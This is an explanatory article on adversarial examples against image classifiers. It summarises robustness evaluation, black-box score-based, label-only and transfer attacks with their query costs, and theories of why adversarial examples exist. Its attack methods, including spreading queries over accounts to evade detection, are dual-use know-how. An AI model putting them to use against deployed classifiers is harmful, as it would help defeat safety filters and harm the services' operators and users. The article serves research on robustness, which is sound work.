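By 2020 researchers had published dozens of defences, each tested with its own choice of attack, step size and number of steps, and many of the reported results overstated robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed part of the problem to PGD, because its fixed step size is often a poor choice and the cross-entropy loss can fail altogether.

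Multiplying the network's logits by 100 doesn't change its label for any picture. But when the logits 5, 2 and 1 become 500, 200 and 100, the softmax value for "cat" is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient becomes all zeros. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though the network still misclassifies the same pictures.

Croce and Hein proposed a loss that such scaling does not change, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified picture, it is minus the gap between the largest and second-largest logits divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest. It equals −3/4 both for the logits 5, 2 and 1 and for 500, 200 and 100. They also introduced an automatic step size, which starts at twice the budget and halves whenever too few recent steps have raised the loss. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far.

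Their package, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- the self-adjusting PGD with the cross-entropy loss
- the same PGD with a targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine likeliest wrong labels
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses no gradients

AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published deterministic networks and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of them. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8.

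One of these networks shows why a mixture of attacks helps. It labelled 93.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, 89.5% under the cross-entropy attack, 35.8% under Square Attack and 0% under the DLR attack. Its designers had reported 31.4% accuracy under attack. No single attack was always the strongest. The DLR attack usually was on CIFAR-10, but Square Attack was the strongest, or tied for it, on all nine MNIST networks, including one by Mądry and colleagues.

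AutoAttack has since become the common test of defences. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, listed more than 120 of them by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). RobustBench gives each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known under any attack, since another attack may be stronger. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

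### What a failed search leaves open

A failed attack proves very little about a network's robustness, because it tries only a tiny share of the permitted images. Even the strongest PGD run in the MNIST table computed only 2,000 gradients per digit. Carlini and Wagner explain that a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robustness, while an attack can give only an upper bound. If a network's robust accuracy measured with attacks is 60%, the true figure is 60% or lower.

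An attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist, as happened with defensive distillation. This defence trains a second network to imitate the softened output probabilities of the first, and it cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the defence worked by making the inputs to the softmax very large, which is the scaling problem again. They scaled the inputs back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and obtained the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images by altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their later attack succeeded on all of them. The earlier attacks had failed because they could not get a usable gradient, a problem called gradient masking.

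An attacker who has an ordinary network's weights can find adversarial examples for almost every picture, and can usually choose which wrong label the network gives. Anyone who downloads a published network has its weights. For networks trained to resist attack, it is harder to judge whether adversarial examples exist, because strong searches often find none. A failed search may mean that there are none for that picture or that the search missed them, and only a certificate can distinguish the two cases.

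### Attacks that use the returned scores

Many systems keep the weights secret but return a score for each class. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes two ways to attack with scores alone. One is to estimate the gradient. The attacker submits the picture x and a slightly changed copy x + μu, where u is some direction and μ a small number, and computes

slope along u ≈ (L(x + μu) − L(x)) / μ

Estimating a single gradient by changing one pixel value at a time would take about 150,000 queries for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Practical attacks therefore change many values at once in random directions and average the results.

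The other way is random search, which does not use the gradient. The attacker tries a random change and keeps it only if the score of the correct class falls. Square Attack does this with coloured squares of different sizes.

Recent attacks need few queries. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compares Square Attack with an older random search, SimBA, and with the paper's own method, RIBA. RIBA draws perturbations from a probability distribution and trains a tiny second network to predict how well each one will work. It then uses these predictions to improve the distribution, making 120 updates for every query to the target. The table gives the share of correctly labelled pictures on which each attack succeeded within 10,000 queries, and the median number of queries the successful attacks used.

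| Target network | Budget (L∞) | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.8%, 116 queries | 100%, 67 | 100%, 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.05 | 84.8%, 1,021 | 99.6%, 31 | 99.2%, 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.05 | 80.4%, 690 | 99.9%, 102 | 100%, 79 |

Some images took many more queries than the median. On Inception-v3, Square Attack needed an average of 2,779 queries for the hardest 5%. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, RIBA had a lower median than Square Attack but a higher average, at 311 queries compared with 204. The ImageNet budget of 0.05 is about 13 grey levels. Any wrong label counted as a success, so the table is of little use for judging attacks that need a particular label.

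Krone and colleagues also attacked one of the highest-ranked robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench. RIBA and PGD each fooled it on 18 of 100 pictures. PGD had access to the weights and was given as many steps as RIBA had queries. The sample is small, but on these pictures keeping the weights secret gave the network no extra protection.

An attacker who sees an ordinary network's scores can therefore make it give some wrong answer almost as reliably as one who has its weights. The main obstacle is that a service might notice, or charge for, a few hundred nearly identical pictures. Sending the queries in batches reduces the number of rounds. In a test on CIFAR-10, RIBA needed 107 queries on average when it sent them one at a time and only 13 batches when it sent 64 at a time, though the batches contained several times as many queries in total.

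### Attacks that see only the label

A service can withhold the scores and return only the label, such as "cat". Random search then has little to go on, because most small changes don't change the label and the attacker can't tell whether they helped. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes attacks that use scores as generally stronger, partly for this reason, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) identifies the minimal feedback as the central difficulty of attacking without scores.

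The attacker can get round this by starting with a picture that the network already labels differently and moving it towards the original, much as Lowd and Meek did with spam in 2005. Each query tests the midpoint between a picture that gets the original label and one that doesn't, which halves the gap, so ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance. The attacker then tries small sideways changes, sees which ones keep the picture on the wrong side of the boundary, and uses the results to find a direction in which the boundary lies closer to the original.

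The first attack of this kind, the Boundary Attack of 2018, needed over 100,000 queries per ImageNet photograph to find a minimal perturbation, according to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025). Later methods need ten to a thousand times fewer, or roughly 100 to 10,000. The count depends on how small the final change has to be. *Rewriting the Budget* compares methods by the queries they need to reach an L2 size of 10, equivalent to changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by 6 or 7 grey levels.

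Research in the last year has tried to reduce the number of queries further. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tests its method with limits below 20 queries per image. The method succeeds less often at these limits because its warm-up phase alone uses about 15 queries on standard networks and about 25 on robust ones. The ray-search attack of 2025 saves queries by using the gradients of another network, one the attacker does have, as a guide. It was more query-efficient than 13 earlier methods.

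The number of queries can be a poor measure of an attack's difficulty when some queries are riskier for the attacker than others. If someone tries to get a forbidden picture past a filter, each upload the filter catches might lead to a ban, while uploads that pass carry no penalty. *Rewriting the Budget* presents a search that accounts for such differences by making fewer of the riskier queries, even if the total goes up.

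Labels can also serve to build a copy of the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked three commercial services this way in an experiment they published in final form in 2017. They started with 100 to 150 handwritten digits and asked the service to label them. They trained a network of their own, the substitute, on the answers. Then they made a new digit from each old one,

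x_new = x + λ · sign(∂F(x)/∂x)

where F is the substitute's output for the label the service gave, and λ was 0.1. The new digits lie in directions where the substitute's answer changes fastest, which is where more labels are most informative. They asked the service to label these too, retrained the substitute, and repeated the cycle, doubling the collection each time. Finally they ran FGSM on the substitute with ε = 0.3 and sent the results to the service.

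MetaMind's service mislabelled 84.24% of the altered digits, even though the substitute classified only 81.2% of ordinary digits correctly. Another substitute, built from digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, was right on 67.0%, and MetaMind's service still mislabelled 78.72% of the digits made with it. When the researchers used a simple linear substitute and only 800 queries, Amazon's service mislabelled 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's mislabelled 88.94%.

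These numbers come from attacks on easy targets. The researchers uploaded the MNIST training images, and each service automatically trained a model on them. The models classified 92% to 95% of ordinary digits correctly, and Amazon's was a linear model. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) stresses that the Google product in the experiment differs from Google's Cloud Vision, a ready-made system that Google trained on large amounts of its own data. The budget of 0.3 was also large, and the attackers didn't choose which wrong answer the model gave. As ε grew, MetaMind's model classified most of the digits as 4 or 8.

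The experiment does show that an attacker can copy a simple classifier well enough to fool it with no scores, no weights and hardly any data. The method also needs few queries per image, because the attacker can reuse the substitute. One substitute yielded altered versions of all 10,000 test digits after between 800 and 6,400 queries in total, while RIBA, at 107 queries an image, would need more than a million for as many CIFAR-10 images. Papernot and colleagues add that an attacker could split the queries among several accounts, which would make them hard to spot.

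So the premise holds for attackers who see only labels, but they need many queries. That is a minor obstacle if a service allows thousands of free queries. If it allows five a day, an attacker who knows nothing else about the service can do little except rely on transfer.

### Attacks without any queries

An attacker who can't query the target may still have a similar network, called a surrogate, and can hope that adversarial examples computed on it transfer, meaning that they also fool the target. The first transfer experiments, with small networks and handwritten digits, gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues have since tested over a hundred methods under the same conditions on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. They computed most of the perturbations on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and counted how often other networks mislabeled the perturbed photographs.

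| Method | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| The same with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |

The plain attack is nearly perfect on the surrogate but poor on the other networks, especially ViT and Swin, which are transformers and so have a very different structure from ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because the attack exploits quirks of the one network it has access to. Momentum, which adds part of the previous steps to each new one, steadies the direction and helps a little. Computing gradients on many altered copies of the picture (shifted, resized, mixed with other pictures) helps much more, since a perturbation that works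 on all the copies relies less on any one quirk. OPS, the best of these methods, also adds random perturbations to the copies.

In the column for the adversarially trained network, almost every weak attack scores about 40%, however well it does on the other networks, so most of that 40% is probably the network's ordinary error rate. If so, the best method adds about 20 percentage points, far less than on the other networks.

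OPS also came first among more than a hundred candidates, many of them developed on these same kinds of networks and pictures, so a new target may prove harder. Results vary more in other studies. In one set of tests in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025), an earlier attack called TGR used a vision transformer as its surrogate. It fooled other transformers 31% to 66% of the time, ordinary convolutional networks 20% to 37%, and convolutional networks with adversarial training 10% to 16%. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports transfer rates of 91.1% to 93.4% between transformers and 72% to 82.4% between convolutional networks. An attacker therefore does best with a surrogate from the same family as the target, but may not know which family that is.

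A budget of 16 grey levels is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, and a careful viewer might notice the change. With that budget, an attacker who will accept any wrong answer from an undefended ImageNet network now has a good chance of getting one on the first attempt, without having queried the network before.

The evidence that attacks transfer is much weaker when the attacker wants a specific wrong label. All the transfer rates in the table count any wrong label as a success. Wang and colleagues allow targeted attacks 300 steps and untargeted ones 10, which suggests that it is much harder to make a second network produce one specific mistake. An attacker who needs a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign, and who gets a single try at a network nobody outside the company has seen, can't rely on these methods.

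## Why adversarial examples exist

Attackers can find adversarial examples for almost any ordinary network, and many of these also fool networks the attacker has never seen. Random noise of the same size does little harm. A good explanation has to account for all three facts. The cause also affects whether the problem can be fixed. Better training might remove adversarial examples if they came from overfitting, but no training would if they followed from the geometry of high-dimensional space.

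### Pockets or directions

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" distributed through pixel space much as the rational numbers are distributed along a line. There is a rational number between any two numbers, yet a number picked at random has zero probability of being rational. If adversarial examples were distributed this way, a test set would never include one, but an attacker could find one next to every image.

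Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image further and further along the sign of its input gradient and found that the wrong labels filled a continuous stretch of the line. If each wrong answer sat at a precise spot, an attacker who overshot it would be expected to get the right answer back. The researchers concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters most, and that any direction works if it points at least partly along the gradient and the step is long enough. This fits the transfer results of 2013, when lengthening a perturbation made it much more likely to fool a second network. It also explains why one perturbation can work on many different images.

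Combining several networks gives little protection against adversarial examples, which is evidence against the idea that they come from pockets peculiar to each network. Averaging the networks' answers should remove the effect of such pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST from different random starts and combined their answers. The combination misclassified 91.1% of adversarial digits when the attack targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when it targeted only one. A single network had a similar error rate. Pockets also don't explain why two networks that misclassify the same image often agree on the wrong class.

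### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are too linear. Take a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A perturbation δ changes the score to

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

As in the fast gradient sign method, the attacker's best choice within an L∞ budget of ε is δ = ε · sign(w). If m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, then

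w·δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. If each value changes by ε = 0.007, as in the panda picture, and the weights have an average magnitude of m = 0.01, each change adds an average of only 0.00007 to the score, but together they add 10.5. That is enough to raise a logistic classifier's confidence in a class from 0.7% to 99.6%.

A perturbation with random signs has far less effect, because most of the contributions cancel. If the weights are all about the same size, the typical change is εm√n, or about 0.03. The computed perturbation has √n times the effect, or 388 times here, although both perturbations change every value by the same amount. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures, because the classifier responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if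 other signals in the picture are much stronger.

Designers make deep networks nearly linear over short distances, though not overall, because that makes them easier to train. A ReLU, for example, is a straight line on either side of zero. The account therefore predicts that a single step along the sign of the gradient should fool deep networks, and it does. It also predicts that strongly non-linear classifiers, such as RBF networks, should resist these attacks better. One RBF network got 55.4% of such adversarial digits wrong and had low confidence in its mistakes. However, RBF networks generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper versions that resisted attack, but could not train them to label even the training images well.

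"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposes that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. Because learning generalizes, different halves of a dataset lead to similar weights, and similar weights have similar weaknesses. The paper tests this by giving two shallow classifiers adversarial digits that had fooled a maxout network. The linear one (softmax) repeated maxout's wrong label on 54.6% of them, and an RBF network did so on 16.0%. Much of this gap arises because the two classifiers make mistakes at different rates. Among the digits that each classifier also got wrong, softmax matched maxout's label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

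Random guessing among the nine wrong digits would match maxout's answer 11% of the time, so even the RBF network agreed with maxout far more often than chance. Some of the agreement probably comes from digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, which any classifier might confuse. The main evidence for shared linear behaviour is that softmax's agreement rate was 30 points higher than the RBF network's. Goodfellow and colleagues say shared linear behaviour explains a significant share of the transferred mistakes, but not all.

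Linearity does not fully explain adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues object that if a network were linear over the whole perturbation budget, many small steps would do no better than one large step. On ResNet-50, ten steps succeeded about twice as often as one. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

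The formula εmn also leaves out the size of ordinary scores. If each pixel in every image is repeated four times, and each copy gets the original pixel's weight, the attack moves the score four times as far. But ordinary scores are also four times as large, so the attacker needs the same ε as before. Having many inputs is therefore not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. It must also respond much more strongly to the attacker's direction than to the differences between ordinary images.

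### A boundary that leans towards the data

One way this can happen takes only two measurements to describe. Suppose the first measurement is −1 for every cat and +1 for every dog, while the second is 0 for all of them. A classifier that answers "dog" when the first measurement is positive is always right. So is one that answers "dog" when

first + 50 × second > 0

because the second measurement never varies. With the first classifier, a dog at (1, 0) is a distance of 1 from the boundary. With the second it is only 0.02 away, since lowering the second measurement by 0.02 brings the score to zero. No test on ordinary cats and dogs can tell the two classifiers apart.

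Tanay and Griffin suggested in 2016 that adversarial examples arise from "boundary tilting". In their account, photographs lie on a thin sheet within pixel space, and the decision boundary tilts until it passes close to the sheet. Adversarial examples then lie just off the sheet, in directions along which photographs hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilt to overfitting, so regularisation should reduce it.

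Heavy regularisation made the linear MNIST classifiers of 2013 harder to fool but much less accurate. If the steep directions were useless products of overfitting, removing them should not have reduced accuracy so much. Salvatore and colleagues also cite evidence that some adversarial examples lie on the sheet, where tilting can't explain them.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks respond to these directions because they help to identify the class. They call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget:

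- useful: E[y · f(x)] > 0
- robustly useful: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small adversarial change can make it misleading. Suppose feature A averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats with a standard deviation of 1, and feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both are normally distributed, A alone gives the right answer 84% of the time and B alone 98%. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2 reduces A's accuracy to 79% and B's to 2%. If the features vary independently, the classifier that is most accurate without an attack gives B forty times the weight of A. Training that rewards only accuracy does not discourage reliance on B, and because B varies so little, the resulting decision boundary looks tilted.

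To find out whether adversarial perturbations contain real information about classes, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Alter each training image, within an L2 budget of 0.5, so that the network gives it the next class on the list. A cat becomes a "deer" and a deer becomes a "dog".
3. Replace each label with the new class, so that to a person every label looks wrong.
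4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network got 43.7% of test images right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. It must have learned from the perturbations, because a network that learned only from the visible animals would call cats "deer" and get nearly every test image wrong. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random instead of shifting them, accuracy was 63.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 64.4% with shifted labels and 87.9% with random ones.

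The shifted labels provide the better evidence. With random labels, the visible content of a picture is unrelated to its new label, so the network can learn from even a faint visible trace of the target class in the perturbation. With shifted labels, relying on the visible animal consistently leads to the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues repeated both versions with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network. These perturbations should contain few invisible patterns. Accuracy was still 25.2% with random labels but only 5.8% with shifted ones.

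They also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically in its last hidden layer. The new picture therefore kept mainly the features that network uses. A second network, trained in the ordinary way on these new pictures, correctly labelled 85.4% of normal test images and 21.9% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.5. A network trained the same way on the original pictures got 0% under the same attack. Only the training data differed, so at least part of the vulnerability comes from the data.

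This suggests another explanation of transfer. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same non-robust features, so changing those features fools all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. This is a correlation across five designs, but it is what the explanation predicts.

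In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace suggests instead that the new network might be copying the old one through its labels, a process called distillation. He adds that networks can learn a surprising amount from other kinds of wrongly labelled pictures. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the second can't be copying the first one's weights. It could be copying the features that the first network uses, but that is Engstrom and colleagues' own hypothesis, and copying would help on new images only if those features were useful.

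*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. If they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to use them alone to learn good general-purpose representations as well as to predict labels. This is a stricter test than Ilyas and colleagues set. A pattern that fails it can still help predict the labels of one dataset, which is all an attack on a classifier requires.

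### Some are bugs

Other adversarial examples seem to contain no useful patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made them by attacking one network while protecting ten others trained on the same data from different random starts. Writing f for the target network, f₁ to f₁₀ for the others, t for the chosen wrong label and y for the correct one, the attack is

minimise L(f, x + δ, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

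The first term pushes the target towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten on the correct label. Nakkiran compared the results with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255.

| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target network gives the chosen label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| A newly trained network gives the chosen label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on the relabelled examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |

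The new network in the second row played no part in making the examples. It had the same design and training data as the target, which makes transfer unusually easy and helps to explain PGD's 52.1%. The last row repeats the shifted-label experiment. The network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned what a person would have learned from those labels, and gave the shifted label to 75.9% of ordinary test images.

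Nakkiran also constructed data with no fragile patterns. Every image is either all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 to +1, a simple linear classifier can separate the two kinds of image perfectly even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data. But once it had fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on nearly every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to change its answer sharply between similar images, so in this case overfitting caused the fragility.

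Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had argued that removing the bugs would not be enough. They add that Nakkiran's examples support the link between features and transfer, since the examples from which a new network learned nothing also failed to fool it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes such "adversarial bugs" as blind spots in one set of weights.

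An attacker who has the network's weights can exploit its bugs, but one relying on transfer needs weaknesses that other networks share. A training method that removed only the bugs would therefore do little against transfer attacks.

### Arguments from high dimension

Some arguments don't depend on how networks work at all. Suppose that images were random points with n coordinates, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A typical point then has an L2 length of √n, or about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. By a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a region has probability p, then the probability of landing within distance r of it is at least

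Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Let the region be the set of points that a classifier gets wrong, and let p be 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, at least half of all points lie within 2.33 of an error, and 99% lie within 4.65. These distances stay the same as n grows, while the images get longer. With 3,072 coordinates, 2.33 is about 4% of an image's length. A classifier that is right 99% of the time would then have an error close to most of its inputs, whatever its design.

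In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues proved a result of this kind for points on two high-dimensional spheres, one inside the other. Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to classes spread over a sphere or a cube, provided no class is too concentrated in a small part of it. Under these assumptions, no training method can prevent adversarial examples unless it reduces errors to almost nothing.

Photographs almost certainly break the assumption that images are spread out. The inequality holds for any region, including the set of pictures that really show dogs. If a tenth of all images showed dogs, half of all images would lie within 1.28 of a dog picture, and changing a picture of a frog or a ship by about 2% of its length would often turn it into a picture of a dog. Real photographs don't behave like that. By Salvatore and colleagues' measure, photographs of one class vary along only about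 10 dimensions. In a 10-dimensional version of the example, a typical point has a length of 3.2, so 2.33 is no longer a small distance. Ilyas and colleagues object that these results can't fully explain what happens in practice, because researchers have trained reasonably robust networks on standard datasets.

The same mathematics applies much better to noise, which is spread out by construction. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to one CIFAR-10 picture, and suppose the network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies. If the nearby decision boundary is flat, it lies 2.33σ from the clean picture, while the noise has a typical length of 55σ, so a perturbation one twenty-fourth as long as the noise can reach the boundary. Ford and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples are a natural consequence of the errors networks make on noisy images. Ilyas and colleagues replied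 that this does not explain those errors.

High dimension may also make robustness harder to learn. Ilyas and colleagues describe a model by Schmidt and colleagues in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier in d dimensions, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows like √d. Robust classifiers exist in this model, and the obstacle to learning them is a lack of data.

### A theorem about untrained networks

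In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) make assumptions about the network instead of the data. They prove that for any fixed image with values no larger than 1, one gradient step of bounded length changes a random convolutional network's answer with at least 95% probability. The bound on the step's length doesn't grow with the number of values N in the image. If most of those values are not close to zero, the image's length grows like √N, so the step is about 1/√N of that length, times a constant that depends on the network's depth and activation function.

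A simplified version of the proof follows the gradient continuously instead of in one step. The network has two classes, and the sign of its output decides between them. With high probability, three things are true of a large enough network:

- the output for the image x has size at most a
- the gradient of the output at x has length at least C
- the gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C from x

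Within that distance, the gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3. Following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least 4a/3, enough to make a positive output negative.

The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers whose width does not grow much from one layer to the next. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes the ReLU but includes smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel expect similar methods to work for the ReLU. Most importantly, the weights must be random, as they are before training. Such a network has not yet learned to classify inputs, so the theorem shows only that its label changes, not that a correct answer becomes wrong.

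The theorem supports the linear account because its proof works by showing that the gradient stays almost constant near the image. The theorem also shows that a network can be fragile before it has seen any data, so neither overfitting nor non-robust features can be the only source of fragility. It does not establish whether training can remove this fragility.

### How much of pixel space counts as "cat"

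Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a label as the set of all images to which the network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. For "cat", this set can include images that look like noise to a person. They hypothesize that the set extends in so many directions that every image, including a photograph of a truck, lies close to it.

They measure how many dimensions a set of images fills with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the set's principal directions, the ratio is

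(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions variance is spread across. Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give only about 1.5, because one direction dominates. The ratio is about 3,060 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, about 250 for the most robust networks, and 10 for real photographs. On ImageNet, it is above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, has a region just as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

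A toy model links this to distance. If the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a space of D dimensions, and R is the root mean square of its radii, the average squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

With D = 3,072, the distance falls from about 22 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 7 for one that extends in every direction (squared distances of about 500 and 50). Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of only 1.74, so the toy model reproduces the trend, but its adversarial perturbations are larger than usual.

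The other evidence is that, across 18 networks, those with smaller participation ratios tend to have higher robust accuracy and confident regions that are further from random starting images. In a few classes of the most robust networks, with ratios of about 80 to 140, images found by starting from noise look like a deer, a dog or a horse. This pattern appeared even though nobody had trained these networks to shrink their confident regions.

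However, it doesn't show that the size of the regions causes the vulnerability. The searches for these images start from random noise, so if a network is easy to fool, they stop almost where they began, and the images are still nearly pure noise. Noise varies in every direction, so the images' participation ratio will be high. The distances come from the same searches, so the two measurements are not independent. Starting from photographs gives similar distances, which makes the distances more convincing but doesn't solve this problem with the dimensions. A better test would be to train networks to have smaller confident regions and see whether they became harder to fool.

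### Features that share neurons

Two papers from 2025 trace the vulnerability to the way networks store information. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. A layer with d neurons has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. To store more features, the network has to let the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1. When a later layer reads feature j, it gets

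aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

The second part of a feature's reading is interference from other features, which is usually small because few features are active in any one picture. But suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of a hundred others. An attacker who activates each of those others by only 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the feature's reading, as much as if the feature itself were fully present. As in the linear account, many small changes add up, but here which changes work depends on the overlaps.

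In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition, in which a network stores features that overlap, makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features, with more overlap, when each feature is rarely active. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per neuron, except for a dip where features form opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition, which suggests that each affects the other.

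Nobody can yet control superposition directly in a full-sized ResNet-18, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a layer's activity into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks' features overlap less. In the last stage, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as clean pictures. But reconstruction may improve for other reasons, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the vulnerability comes from superposition.

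Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which each input provides evidence for several classes and the correct class, which can always be computed, is the one with the most evidence. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. When the layer had fewer dimensions, the attacks worked. This is good evidence that superposition can cause adversarial examples by itself.

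They also derived a formula for the best perturbation from the overlaps and found that PGD's perturbations matched it closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because in their linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and PGD follows gradients by design. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also cautions that an attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

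Their more informative experiment tested how often attacks transfer between networks trained from different random starts. When the inputs varied independently, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs tended to occur together in pairs, 33% transferred. A stronger pattern of correlations forced almost the same arrangement on every network, and 98% transferred. Ilyas and colleagues would also expect networks to share weaknesses that come from the training data. The superposition account adds a reason why networks that solve the same task equally well may not share them.

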